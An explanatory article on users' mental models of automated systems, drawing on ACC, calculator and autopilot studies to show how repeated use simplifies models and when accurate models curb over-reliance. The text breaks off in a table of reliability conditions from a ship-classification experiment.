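# Mental models of automated systems: how repeated use shapes what users expect to fail, and whether accurate models prevent over-reliance

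## What a mental model of an automated system is

A mental model of an automated system is the picture of the system that a user relies on to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people reason by running small internal models of outside events, and since the early 1980s researchers have applied the idea to people who use calculators, software, aircraft and cars. Much of the interest is practical, because a user with the wrong picture may leave a task to a machine when the machine can't do it.

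Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds the driver's chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, is a simple example. Suppose a driver has used ACC for a year, and the car has always slowed correctly behind moving vehicles but has never met a stationary one with ACC on. Now the driver comes round a bend and finds a queue at a standstill. The driver probably expects the car to brake, because it always has. But many ACC systems respond late, or not at all, to a vehicle that was already stationary when it came into view. Some also release control below a minimum speed (Liu and Hiraoka, 2018, *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*), so they cannot bring the car to a stop even behind a vehicle they have followed for miles.

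The driver may well have read about this in the owner's manual, but that helps less than one might hope. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) draws on a two-month study of new ACC users, all of whom had read the manual, and notes that limits drivers never meet on the road drop out of their mental models. So after a year without problems, a driver's mental model can fit everything that has happened so far and still be wrong about the queue.

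### Norman's four distinctions

The vocabulary for describing this comes largely from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In a 1983 chapter, Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, separated four things that people easily run together. With his notation, and the driver above as the example, they are:

- the target system, t: the ACC in this particular car;
- the conceptual model, C(t): the accurate, consistent and complete description of the ACC that engineers and teachers work out and try to convey;
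- the user's mental model, M(t): whatever the driver actually believes about the ACC;
- the researcher's conceptualisation of that mental model, C(M(t)): what a psychologist writes down after watching and questioning the driver.

Ideally M(t) would correspond closely to C(t), but Norman thought that all too often it does not. He also set out what a mental model needs to be useful, and two of his requirements matter a good deal for cars. The first is observability: the states in the model should match things the user can see. An ACC display does this when it lights up a small car symbol to show that the sensor has found a vehicle ahead. The software's rule for discarding stationary objects usually has no symbol, so the driver has nothing visible to connect it with. The second requirement is predictive power, which means that people must be able to "run" the model in their heads and form an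 expectation.

He observed that people's mental models are incomplete and that their ability to run them is severely limited. The models are unstable, since people forget details, especially of a system they have not used for a while. The models also lack firm boundaries, so users mix up similar devices. He also observed that users keep "superstitious" habits they know to be unnecessary, and that they will do extra physical work to avoid thinking, particularly if one simple rule then covers several devices.

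Norman's best evidence came from watching experienced users solve arithmetic problems on three types of pocket calculator while thinking aloud, then questioning them about their methods. Everyone pressed CLEAR too often. On the simple four-function calculator, this made some sense, because clearing all the registers took two presses. The other two types did not need clearing between problems, but people cleared them anyway. Users of the stack calculator (on which one enters the numbers first and the operation afterwards) also pressed ENTER too often. One explained that pressing it twice was "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable". Yet when a problem on the four-function machine required clearing the display halfway through, one person balked for fear of erasing the stored numbers too.

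Norman's observations are informal and include no counts, and a calculator, unlike ACC, does nothing until someone presses a key. The calculator users' errors were also safe, because people who doubted their own understanding did more work than they had to. "It brakes for whatever is in front" is a simple rule that covers every car the driver is likely to rent, but it leaves the driver with less to do than an accurate rule would. The preference for simple rules that made Norman's calculator users too careful could therefore plausibly make a driver careless.

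### Models that users build through use

According to Norman, people form mental models by interacting with a system and keep modifying them until they get a workable result. This process does not guarantee a correct model, because people can stop revising once the model no longer causes trouble.

In their review *Mental Models: Concepts for Human-Computer Interaction Research* (1993), Nancy Staggers and Anthony Norcio treated a mental model as an internal representation that the users of a system create for themselves. Staggers wrote the review with Norcio, and Norman wrote his 1983 chapter alone, though the idea that users build their models through interaction is sometimes credited to "Staggers and Norman". Staggers and Norcio defined the form of mental models as "organized structures consisting of objects and their relationships" (quoted in Doyle and Ford, *Mental Models Concepts for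 System Dynamics Research*, 1997). For ACC, the objects would be the driver's own car, the car ahead, the sensor and the set speed, and the relationships would include "if the sensor picks up a slower car, mine slows down". Doyle and Ford also list the review among works documenting that novices' models of how computers work had serious flaws that interfered with learning.

*Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) describes the review as an analysis of the existing theories and an account of what the term means for people who use computers, and notes that the field has moved on in the thirty years since. The review is still a reasonable source for the claim that users construct their own models. Later work differs on whether those models improve with practice. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (2023), a driving study, states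 that users' mental models of an automated driving system become more accurate the more they interact with it, though a driver who misreads the display may build a wrong one. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) is less optimistic. It argues that operators normally start from facts they learned in training, then mix in unchecked beliefs through repeated interaction. It also argues that their knowledge stays incomplete however long they practise, because a complex system can behave in more ways than anyone could learn.

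The two views are compatible if using a system corrects only the parts of a user's mental model that come up during use. Liu and Hiraoka describe drivers as updating their models by comparing the state they predicted with the state they recognise. A driver who never encounters a stationary car cannot make that comparison for stationary cars, however far they drive.

Researchers agree less about what a mental model is. Doyle and Ford reviewed definitions from several fields and found disagreement over whether mental models last for years or only for the length of a problem, whether they consist of images or beliefs, whether people can report them, and whether a person has one model of a system or several. Some psychologists doubted that people reason with models at all, and thought they relied mostly on abstract rules. In 1986, the engineering psychologists William Rouse and Nancy Morris responded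 to the same confusion by defining mental models by their function, which is to let people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. This definition is the most useful for discussing automation because researchers can check drivers' expectations against the car without knowing how the mind produces them.

One objection to this definition is that it omits a system's purpose. Carroll and Olson, in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987), left out descriptions of a system's purpose and form because such information seems shallow and unhelpful when someone is trying to get a task done. Liu and Hiraoka's comparison of ACC with automatic emergency braking suggests that purpose does matter to drivers. Both systems slow the car, but ACC exists to spare the driver effort and emergency braking exists to deal with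 an imminent crash. A driver who mistakes ACC for a crash-avoidance system is wrong about its purpose, and the error could be fatal.

### Knowing how to use it, how it works and where it fails

In *From Use to Oversight*, a study of AI writing assistants, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) distinguish between functional and structural mental models, following earlier research on music recommenders. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it. A structural model adds knowledge of how the system works inside. A driver with a functional model of adaptive cruise control (ACC) knows which button sets the speed, how to widen the gap, and that touching the brake switches the system off. A driver with a structural model also knows that a radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and that software classifies objects as vehicles or not.

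Carroll and Olson divide functional knowledge into two kinds. Some users know only fixed sequences of actions, learned more or less by rote. For example, people at the University of Michigan printed files by typing long command strings that were nearly meaningless to them. Carroll and Olson suggest that the notes people stick to their screens are a good clue to how common this is. Other users know several methods and can choose the one that suits the situation. Carroll and Olson reserve the term "mental model" for knowledge of how the system works, because only that knowledge lets a user devise actions for a new task and explain why an action had its result. Most later writers, including Rismani and colleagues, also count functional knowledge as a mental model.

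The usual view, as given in UC Irvine's teaching notes *Mental models*, is that functional models are good for everyday use, while structural models are good for breakdowns but hard to acquire from use alone. If so, the driver in the opening example was unlikely to learn about the sensor just by driving. However, these are course notes, not an experiment, and they omit that functional knowledge can include a system's limits. A driver can know that the system does not brake for stationary cars, and act on that knowledge, without having heard of radar.

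Structural knowledge can let users work out limits that nobody has listed. Liu and Hiraoka give several examples. Lane-keeping systems use cameras to look for painted lines, so a driver who knows this can guess that they will fail where the paint is worn. Raindrops and snowflakes reflect the millimetre waves that some emergency braking systems use, which can lead to false detections. Glare and shadow interfere with systems that use cameras. In each case, a driver could in principle infer the limit from the mechanism, given time to think.

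Knowing the limits of a system is also different from knowing its reliability, the share of occasions on which it performs correctly. Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Say that ACC closes on another vehicle 1,000 times. In 995 cases the other vehicle is moving, and ACC handles all of them. In the remaining 5 it is stationary, and ACC handles 1. Overall reliability is the success rate in each kind of situation, weighted by how often that situation comes up:

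(0.995 × 100%) + (0.005 × 20%) = 99.6%

A driver who believes that ACC works 99.6% of the time is correct, but the belief is nearly useless when approaching a queue of stationary traffic, where ACC works only 20% of the time. A driver who never encounters stationary traffic will see a 100% success rate and can't discover the problem by counting, however carefully. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explaining AI, says a good mental model should help the user understand the system's limits and boundary conditions as well as predict its ordinary operation.

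### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Mental models matter for safety because people act on them, but the terms used to describe this, such as trust and reliance, overlap enough to cause confusion. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely used review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver on a wet motorway trusts adaptive cruise control (ACC) in this sense if they feel confident that it will keep its distance when the lorry ahead slows down. Reliance is behaviour, such as keeping both feet off the pedals and letting the ACC slow the car.

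Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A mental model supplies many of the beliefs, but many other things can affect what the user does, so a correct belief does not guarantee correct behaviour. For example, a driver may trust adaptive cruise control completely and still not bother to switch it on for a two-minute stretch of road.

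*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance is commonly defined as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing a task to the system when one should not. The driver who leaves the braking to ACC when approaching the stationary queue does the latter. Over-reliance is typically unintentional, unlike recklessness. Over-trust is the corresponding fault in attitude. According to Liu and Hiraoka, it requires both that the driver trusts the system and that the system cannot cope with the task at hand. A driver's confidence can therefore be well placed behind a moving lorry and become over-trust a few seconds later, when the lorry changes lanes and uncovers a parked van, even though the driver's attitude has not changed.

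Lee and See describe the same fault in terms of calibration, which is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Trust can be too high (over-trust) or too low (distrust). Someone whose trust hardly changes between situations ACC handles well and situations it handles badly has what they call poor "resolution", even if their average level of trust is about right. The driver who knew only the 99.6% figure would have this problem.

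Under-use, which researchers often call disuse, is the opposite failure. A driver under-uses ACC if it once braked sharply for no visible reason and they never switch it on again, even on long empty motorways where it works well. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* cites experiments in which people favoured the automation and others in which they favoured manual control, so there seems to be no single human bias to correct for. Training that only makes people warier will replace some over-reliance with some under-use.

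*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds general agreement on three elements of complacency: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. For example, after an hour of uneventful ACC, a driver looks up from the radio only every ten seconds and so brakes late when the car ahead does something unexpected. The third element is debatable because, taken strictly, it means that a driver who checked just as rarely but never had to react quickly was not complacent. For most purposes it is better to define complacency as checking too rarely for the risk, and to treat the late braking as a consequence.

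Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking and thinking for oneself. For example, a driver may follow a navigation system's instruction to turn left past a clearly visible no-entry sign. Researchers call this an error of commission because the driver acts on bad advice. The same habit can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act when they should. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, since both involve too little checking, but the driver's error doesn't require a long period of monitoring and could happen on the first day of using the system.

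None of these faults implies a wrong mental model. The driver with the radio might still be able to explain that ACC does not respond to stationary cars.

### How researchers measure a mental model

Researchers can't inspect a user's mental model, M(t), directly, so they have to construct their own account of it, C(M(t)). According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), they can do this in only two ways, by asking people to report their own thinking or by inferring the model from what people do.

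Questionnaires are the easiest way to ask users about their mental models. A researcher can give hundreds of drivers the same items ("Will the system brake for a stationary vehicle?") and score the answers against the conceptual model, as most studies of what drivers know about ACC do. But a driver may have a strange and dangerous belief that the researcher didn't think to ask about. The items can also change a driver's mental model, for example by prompting the driver to consider stationary vehicles for the first time. When the questions come after a period of use, the answers also depend on memory, a weakness that *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions* (2026) raises about post-use surveys and interviews in general. And a driver who answers correctly at a desk may not recall the fact while driving at 110 kilometres an hour.

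Researchers come closer to testing what a mental model is for when they describe or show a situation and ask people to predict what the system will do next. In an established method that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed to measure situation awareness, the researcher pauses a simulation now and then and asks the participant about the state of the world. A study of ACC could pause the scene just as the queue comes into view. However, the pause gives participants time to reason that they wouldn't have in traffic. A correct prediction can also rest on a wrong explanation. Someone who expects the ACC to ignore the queue "because the road is wet" will pass this test and then wrongly expect it to brake on a dry day.

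Think-aloud reports, the method Norman used in his work on calculators, can reveal such reasons, as well as beliefs that no one would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. But people are unreliable at reporting their own thinking. Doyle and Ford, partly following Norman, note that people may not be aware of what their models contain, may invent an explanation because someone has asked for one, or may shift their answers towards what they think the researcher wants. Thinking aloud also gives drivers another task to do while driving.

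Measuring behaviour avoids the problems of introspection. For adaptive cruise control (ACC) that cannot stop the car, Liu and Hiraoka suggest filming the driver's foot from the moment the vehicle ahead begins to slow until the car reaches the speed at which ACC disengages. If the foot never moves towards the brake, this suggests that the driver expects the system to stop the car. With advisory systems, researchers often count how many suggestions people accept, though some only ask about future use. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance" as participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions, and distinguished it from actual reliance.

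Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a driver's mental model, because workload, stress and fatigue also affect what a driver does. Eye-tracking records have also proved hard to link to particular thoughts. A driver who holds a foot over the brake may know the system's limit, or may just dislike how late it brakes. A driver who keeps a foot on the floor may never have heard of the limit, or may know it and be looking at a phone. Those last two drivers need different remedies, but researchers can't tell them apart from film of the foot unless they also find out, by some other means, what each driver expected the car to do.

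## Theory: how users compare the state they recognise with the state they predicted

Unless someone tells them, drivers can discover that their mental model is wrong only when the car does something the model did not predict. In Liu and Hiraoka's account, drivers compare the recognised state (the condition they judge the car to be in now) with the predicted state (the condition it should be in, now or in a moment, if their mental model is right). An automation surprise occurs when the car departs from the prediction, though the driver may not notice it at the time.

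Suppose a driver is following a lorry with ACC on, and the lorry begins to slow. The comparison runs roughly like this:

1. The driver perceives cues, such as the lorry's brake lights, the shrinking gap, the symbol on the display and the feel of the car.
2. From these the driver judges the present state: ACC is on, it has picked up the lorry, and it is starting to brake.
3. The driver runs the mental model forward: in a few seconds the car will match the lorry's speed and the gap will stop shrinking.
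4. A few seconds later, the driver compares the actual gap with the expected one.
5. If they differ, the driver looks for an explanation. Perhaps the driver misread the display and ACC was off. The situation may have been odd, because the lorry braked unusually hard. The system may be faulty, with mud on the sensor. Or the mental model may be wrong, because this ACC never brakes as firmly as the driver thought.

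Most drivers probably do this without putting it into words. They also need some sense of how large a difference matters, since the gap will never be exactly what they expected. A driver who reacts to every small discrepancy will keep taking over for no reason, and one who tolerates large ones will take over late.

### Norman's account of evaluation

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes a similar process for devices in general, in seven stages. The user forms a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out. The user then perceives the state of the device, interprets it, and evaluates it against the original goal and intention. Norman called the gap between the physical state of the device and the user's goals the "gulf of evaluation". Designers can narrow it with better displays, and users by learning what the displays mean. Norman did not think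 the stages could be cleanly separated, and he expected people to skip or repeat some of them.

Norman's refrigerator shows how evaluation can fail even with only two controls. One was labelled "freezer" and the other "fresh food", but changing either seemed to affect both compartments. Norman suspected that one control set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air from a single cooling unit. The instructions advised waiting 24 hours for the temperature to settle. By then the owner may have forgotten what they changed and be unable to connect the result with it. Drivers can have the same trouble with adaptive cruise control if they choose a setting an hour before they meet the traffic in which it matters.

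Norman's user compares the state of the device with a goal, whereas Liu and Hiraoka's driver compares it with a prediction, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose ACC has switched itself off while the car climbs a hill behind a lorry. The slope slows the car, so the gap still looks right, and a driver who checks only the gap may not realise that ACC is off until the road turns downhill and the car starts rolling towards the lorry. A driver who also expects to see the ACC symbol will notice that it is missing.

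Norman also pointed out that people who monitor an ongoing process start from events more than from goals. An operator sees an indicator drift out of range, diagnoses the problem and acts on that diagnosis. The operator then has to evaluate whether the diagnosis was right, as well as whether the action worked. Drivers using ACC are mostly in this position, because they monitor what the car does.

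### How each step can fail

The user may never perceive the cue. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, gives an example from the Boeing 737. When a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away (a go-around), the autopilot will level off at the chosen altitude only if certain conditions hold, including correct trim of the tail stabiliser. If the trim is wrong, a steady red light comes on, but it is at the edge of the pilot's view, and the pilot is looking mainly at a single display at that moment. Even a pilot who sees the light may not know what a plain red light means.

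A user can also see the cue but misjudge the state. On the same aircraft, the panel that lists the active autopilot modes can show ALT HOLD, the name of the mode that holds the current altitude, while a different mode, vertical navigation, is still in control. The pilot has to look at a neighbouring entry about engine thrust to tell the two modes apart. Another mode, level change, never appears on the panel under its own name.

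Users can predict wrongly when their mental model doesn't fit the present context. Pilots usually practise aborted take-offs at high speed, when pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays connected and moves the levers forward again if the pilot lets go. A pilot who has only practised the high-speed case may see and understand what the aircraft is doing and still be surprised when the levers move.

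Finally, the user may have a good expectation but, like the complacent driver with the radio, not check whether the system has met it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro attributes such surprises mainly to inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that these causes need different remedies. In the examples, practising low-speed aborted take-offs should help with the thrust levers, but the trim light needs a better position and a label.

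### Noticing a mismatch and explaining it away

A user who notices a mismatch may still learn nothing from it. Suppose adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails to slow for a stationary car, and the driver brakes in time. A driver who thinks they misread the display will read it more carefully in future, one who blames the rain will take care in the rain, and one who blames the sensor will have it checked. Only a driver who concludes that ACC doesn't respond to stationary cars will expect it to fail again at the next queue of stopped traffic.

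Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, studied how people make sense of surprising information. They mostly gave situation reports to US Army information officers, but also collected incidents in which drivers had got lost. They call the story a person uses to interpret evidence a "frame". When evidence doesn't fit, people may question the frame, compare it with others or replace it, but they may also preserve it. A lost driver who expects to pass a church and passes a petrol station instead could preserve the frame by deciding that someone must have knocked the church down. Expert officers were much more likely than others to ask good questions about anomalous evidence. But the officers read the reports at their own pace, so even an expert driver with only two seconds to spare may not behave like them.

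Explaining a mismatch away isn't always a mistake. Suppose a driver starts out thinking there is only a 0.1% chance that ACC ignores stationary cars, and otherwise expects it to miss one through some passing glitch 2% of the time. ACC then fails to respond to a stationary car. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it always ignores them is now

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 5%

so a glitch is still much the likelier explanation. If ACC also fails to respond to the next stationary car, the chance rises to about 71%. The driver should therefore be suspicious after the first event and mostly convinced after the second. The danger is in finding a fresh excuse each time. If the driver blames rain on Monday and a sharp bend on Thursday, each excuse may be reasonable by itself, but the driver never puts the two events together.

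### Searching for surprises with a model checker

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed how to find mismatches by computer before any user meets them, using an incident from a flight simulator as an example.

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 airliner simulators. One crew received clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function. This function should make the aircraft level off at the set altitude. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself into "altitude capture", the mode that levels the aircraft off, and disarmed the capture function because it had now been triggered. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel to climb faster.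 This took the autopilot out of altitude capture, and nothing was left to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. On reaching that altitude, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain noticed the mismatch but wrongly concluded that the capture function "didn't arm". It had armed, and the captain's own adjustment had then cancelled the levelling-off. A captain who keeps believing the wrong explanation will presumably check the arming more carefully next time, which will not help. The only cue to the true state was one display window changing from ALT to blank.

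Rushby described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as finite-state machines, which have a limited set of states and rules for which events move them from one state to another. He left out exact speeds and altitudes because only the active modes and whether the aircraft is near its target matter here.

For the mental model, he assumed two simple beliefs that a pilot might well hold. One is that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while the capture function determines whether the climb has a limit. The other is that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The mental model and the autopilot agree as long as this holds:

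pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed) OR (pitch mode is altitude capture)

A model checker is a program that tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that breaks such a rule. Rushby's program took 0.24 seconds to find this one:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
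| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The pilot's model is incomplete from the third row onwards because it omits the altitude capture mode, but nothing goes wrong until the fourth row. A user can hold a simplified model indefinitely without trouble if no sequence of events makes the missing detail matter.

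Rushby then tried a repair suggested by Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the same autopilot by hand. They had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was level. This removed the original problem, but the program found that pressing the altitude hold button now cancelled capture in the autopilot and not in the pilot's mental model. After Rushby fixed that, the program found a third problem. If the pilot pressed the capture button again after levelling-off had begun, the pilot would think capture was off, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the button do nothing at that stage, and the program then searched all seven remaining states and found no divergence.

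He also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the mental model flip at random between "armed" and "not armed", which produced many errors. He then added an imaginary light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the pilot could forget and still predict the result of each action correctly.

The method's main advantage over testing with real pilots is coverage, since a test pilot can fly only a few of the possible sequences. However, a test pilot behaves more like a line pilot than two lines of logic do. The method can show that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will occur or whether a pilot will notice it. Rushby says it cannot address problems with recalling the right mental model or with overloaded attention. He also did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and offered it only as a demonstration.

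Rushby (2001) goes further in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, arguing that most reported automation surprises come from poor design rather than from operators' peculiar mistaken beliefs. In these designs, the system's behaviour depends on changes the operator can't see, so no plausible mental model could fit it. He and his colleagues had found this problem in autopilots for the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Three autopilots with known problems are weak evidence for a claim about most surprises, but the argument is a useful caution against treating every surprise as a gap in the user's knowledge.

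### How practice can simplify a model

Rushby had to guess at the pilot's mental model. Javaux offers an account of how such models develop gaps. He wanted to explain why skilled, experienced pilots had obvious gaps in their understanding of cockpit automation, as Nadine Sarter and David Woods had found in a series of studies in the 1990s. Javaux listed 44 rules for switching between just four of the 737's autopilot modes, and estimated that a pilot might have to remember more than 100 or even 200 rules in all. He proposed that pilots cope by simplifying the rules in two ways.

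Javaux uses the term "frequential simplification" for the way pilots forget conditions that hardly ever make a difference. For example, pressing the ALT HOLD switch makes the 737 hold its current altitude unless the aircraft is already following the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots use the switch on most flights, and the aircraft is rarely following the beam when they press it. They therefore remember the rule as "press the switch and the aircraft holds its altitude". Javaux describes pilots repeatedly pressing the switch without success while the aircraft was following the beam.

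He distinguishes how often a rule is used from how often each of its conditions is satisfied. If the rule is rarely used, the pilot remembers the whole rule poorly. If the rule is used constantly but one condition is nearly always satisfied, the pilot remembers the rule well but forgets that condition. The second case seems more likely to lead to over-reliance, because the pilot confidently expects something specific that is wrong in a few cases.

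In inferential simplification, users fill a gap with a rule from similar cases. Several of the 737's climbing modes level off automatically as the aircraft approaches the chosen altitude, and pilots tend to assume that the go-around mode does the same. It does so only if the trim is suitable and the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began; otherwise, the aircraft keeps climbing. Both conditions are usually met and go-arounds are rare, so pilots have little chance to discover the exceptions. In this case, both kinds of simplification lead to the same wrong rule, that the go-around mode always levels off.

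The driver approaching the stationary queue fits this account well. The full rule is "ACC slows for the vehicle ahead, if the vehicle was moving when the sensor picked it up", but the driver drops the condition because it was nearly always met. A driver who once owned a car that stopped for stationary traffic may also apply that car's rule to one that doesn't.

Incidents on the Airbus A320 show what can happen when a rarely used rule drops out of a pilot's mental model. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe a pilot who is above the normal approach path and has to descend steeply. As Airbus recommended, the pilot has already set the altitude selector to the height for a possible go-around, which is now above the aircraft. The pilot then extends the flaps slightly too early, which lowers the maximum permitted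 speed below the aircraft's current speed. The autopilot's speed protection responds by switching to a mode that heads for the selected altitude, so the aircraft starts to climb. This happened several times in airline service before Airbus offered a design that stays in the descending mode and descends less steeply. To foresee the climb, the pilot would have had to remember a protection that many pilots never see in action, and consider it together with the flap setting and the unusual position of the altitude selector.

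Some simplification is harmless, and even necessary. Crow and colleagues ask how far a mental model can be simplified before it becomes dangerous, and call the simplest safe version a "minimal safe mental model". In a study for Airbus, Javaux asked seven instructors and test pilots to rate, from 1 to 4, how important it was for a pilot to know each condition in 268 mode changes on the A340. For switching on both autopilots at once, the experts thought it essential to know that the approach mode must be active or armed, but gave low ratings to limits on pitch and bank angle. They disagreed widely about some other mode changes. Crow and colleagues warn that experts who rate conditions from memory can miss dangerous combinations, as in the A320 case, and suggest using a model checker to test whether the simplified model is safe.

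The evidence for Javaux's account is suggestive but not strong. He estimated how often each condition arose by interviewing instructors, and he calls his results preliminary. The account explains most of the difficulties that instructors had already reported, which is easier than predicting new ones, though in several cases he predicted a gap that instructors then confirmed. Javaux also found that the airline's operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so some pilots may never have learned the conditions they seem to have forgotten. To tell whether pilots forgot the conditions or never learned them, researchers would have to test the same pilots just after training and again after a year or two of flying.

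If Javaux is right, practice can make a mental model less accurate in exactly the situations where the system fails. Users can't learn about limits they never encounter, and they may also forget limits they once knew.

### When an accurate model prevents over-reliance

Suppose that none of this has happened, and the driver's mental model is accurate. For it to prevent over-reliance at the stationary queue, five things must hold:

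1. The driver knows the limit: this ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle.
2. The driver recognises that the present case falls under it: the vehicles ahead are stationary.
3. The driver predicts the failure early enough to do something about it.
4. The driver is attending to the road and the system at the time.
5. The driver is willing and able to act.

This list combines the theories above, and none of these researchers proposed it. The order isn't strictly chronological, since a driver looking at a phone will not recognise anything.

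A driver with an accurate model knows the system's limits, but still has to recognise a situation that exceeds them. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, make it a design principle that an automated system's limits should be easy for users to identify and interpret. They give ACC as an example, arguing that drivers can easily detect its limits and so can reasonably be left to notice exceptions and take over. This seems right when ACC brakes too weakly behind a moving car, because the driver can feel it, but less right when the car is approaching a stationary queue. From a distance, a stationary car looks much like a slow one.

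A driver who foresees the failure from their mental model can brake sooner than one who notices the mismatch only when ACC doesn't brake. Suppose the queue comes into view 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h. At that speed, the car would reach the queue in 4.9 seconds. Stopping takes about 67 metres of firm braking (at 7 metres per second squared), so the brakes must be on within 2.7 seconds. If reacting and pressing the pedal takes one second, a driver who waits for ACC has only 1.7 seconds to see the queue, give ACC time to respond and decide that it isn't going to.

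Knowledge and attention are partly connected. A driver who knows about stationary vehicles has a reason to look up before a blind bend, and may pay attention at the right moments without watching constantly. This works only if something earlier on the road indicates what is coming.

The last condition covers anything that can stop users from acting on what they know. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, argue that social and motivational processes, as well as cognitive ones, affect people's use of automation. A junior employee may see that an automated recommendation is wrong but follow it anyway, because overruling it means explaining the decision to a manager. Other users are willing to act but don't know how. The pilot in the low-speed aborted take-off has to disconnect the automatic throttle before pulling the levers back, and pulling harder does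 not replace that step.

An accurate model isn't necessary for avoiding over-reliance. A driver who wrongly believes that ACC never brakes will brake for the queue and for everything else. That driver is safe but gets almost no benefit from the system.

### What knowing the limits is worth

A small calculation can show how much a user gains by knowing when to check. The figures are invented. Say that a check costs 1 unit of effort and always catches a failure, while a missed failure costs 200. The system fails in 0.2% of uses, and all of the failures fall within a recognisable 2% of cases. The average cost per use is then:

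| When the user checks | Cost of checking | Cost of missed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0.002 × 200 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only in the recognisable 2% | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

A check is worth making when the chance of failure is above 0.5%. A user who knows only that the system is 99.8% reliable expects a 0.2% failure rate and reasonably never checks. A user who knows the system's limits expects failures in 10% of the recognisable cases and none elsewhere, so checks only the recognisable cases. The benefit comes entirely from choosing which cases to check. Making the same number of checks at random would give an average loss of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.412, slightly worse than the 0.4 from never checking.

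The result depends on the user recognising the cases. If the user catches only a share r of them, the cost per use is

0.4 − 0.38r

so a user who recognises half of them pays 0.21. The other conditions reduce the benefit in the same way. If each of the five held 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold together only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and the cost would be about 0.18. That is less than half the cost of never checking, but about nine times the ideal figure. Recognising the cases also takes some effort on every use, even if it is only a glance, and the calculation treats that effort as free.

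The best strategy changes when a missed failure does more harm. In a car, a missed failure may be a fatal crash, so the ratio of 200 to 1 is far too low. If a missed failure is a loss of 100,000 and everything else stays the same, the average loss per use is 200 for a user who never checks and still 1 for a user who always checks. A user who checks only in the recognisable cases, and recognises 99% of them, loses about 2 per use, nearly all of it from the 1% they don't recognise. At those stakes, even a driver who knows the limits of ACC very well would do better to watch the road all the time.

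## Laboratory experiments on learning a system's reliability from its successes and failures

A user who checks a system only when the risk justifies it needs some idea of how often the system fails. Most users must estimate this from the successes and failures they happen to see. Psychologists have mostly studied this learning with decision aids rather than cars, because an aid can give more than a hundred pieces of advice in a session and the experimenter can choose which ones are wrong.

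### Estimating reliability after every outcome

In three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues, students at the University of Western Australia classified ships on a sea chart with help from an automated adviser. For each ship, the student applied a set of rules to pick one of six types, rated their confidence, then saw the adviser's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the right answer, and the student used a slider to estimate the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported two of the experiments, and *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed all three.

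The experimenters recruited 260 students. The reanalysis left out 20 who did not seem to be trying, either because they gave long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%, or because they left the slider at its starting point more than half the time. The other 240 each worked under one of eight conditions, which differed in how often the adviser was right:

| Condition | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
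|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Low reliability | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
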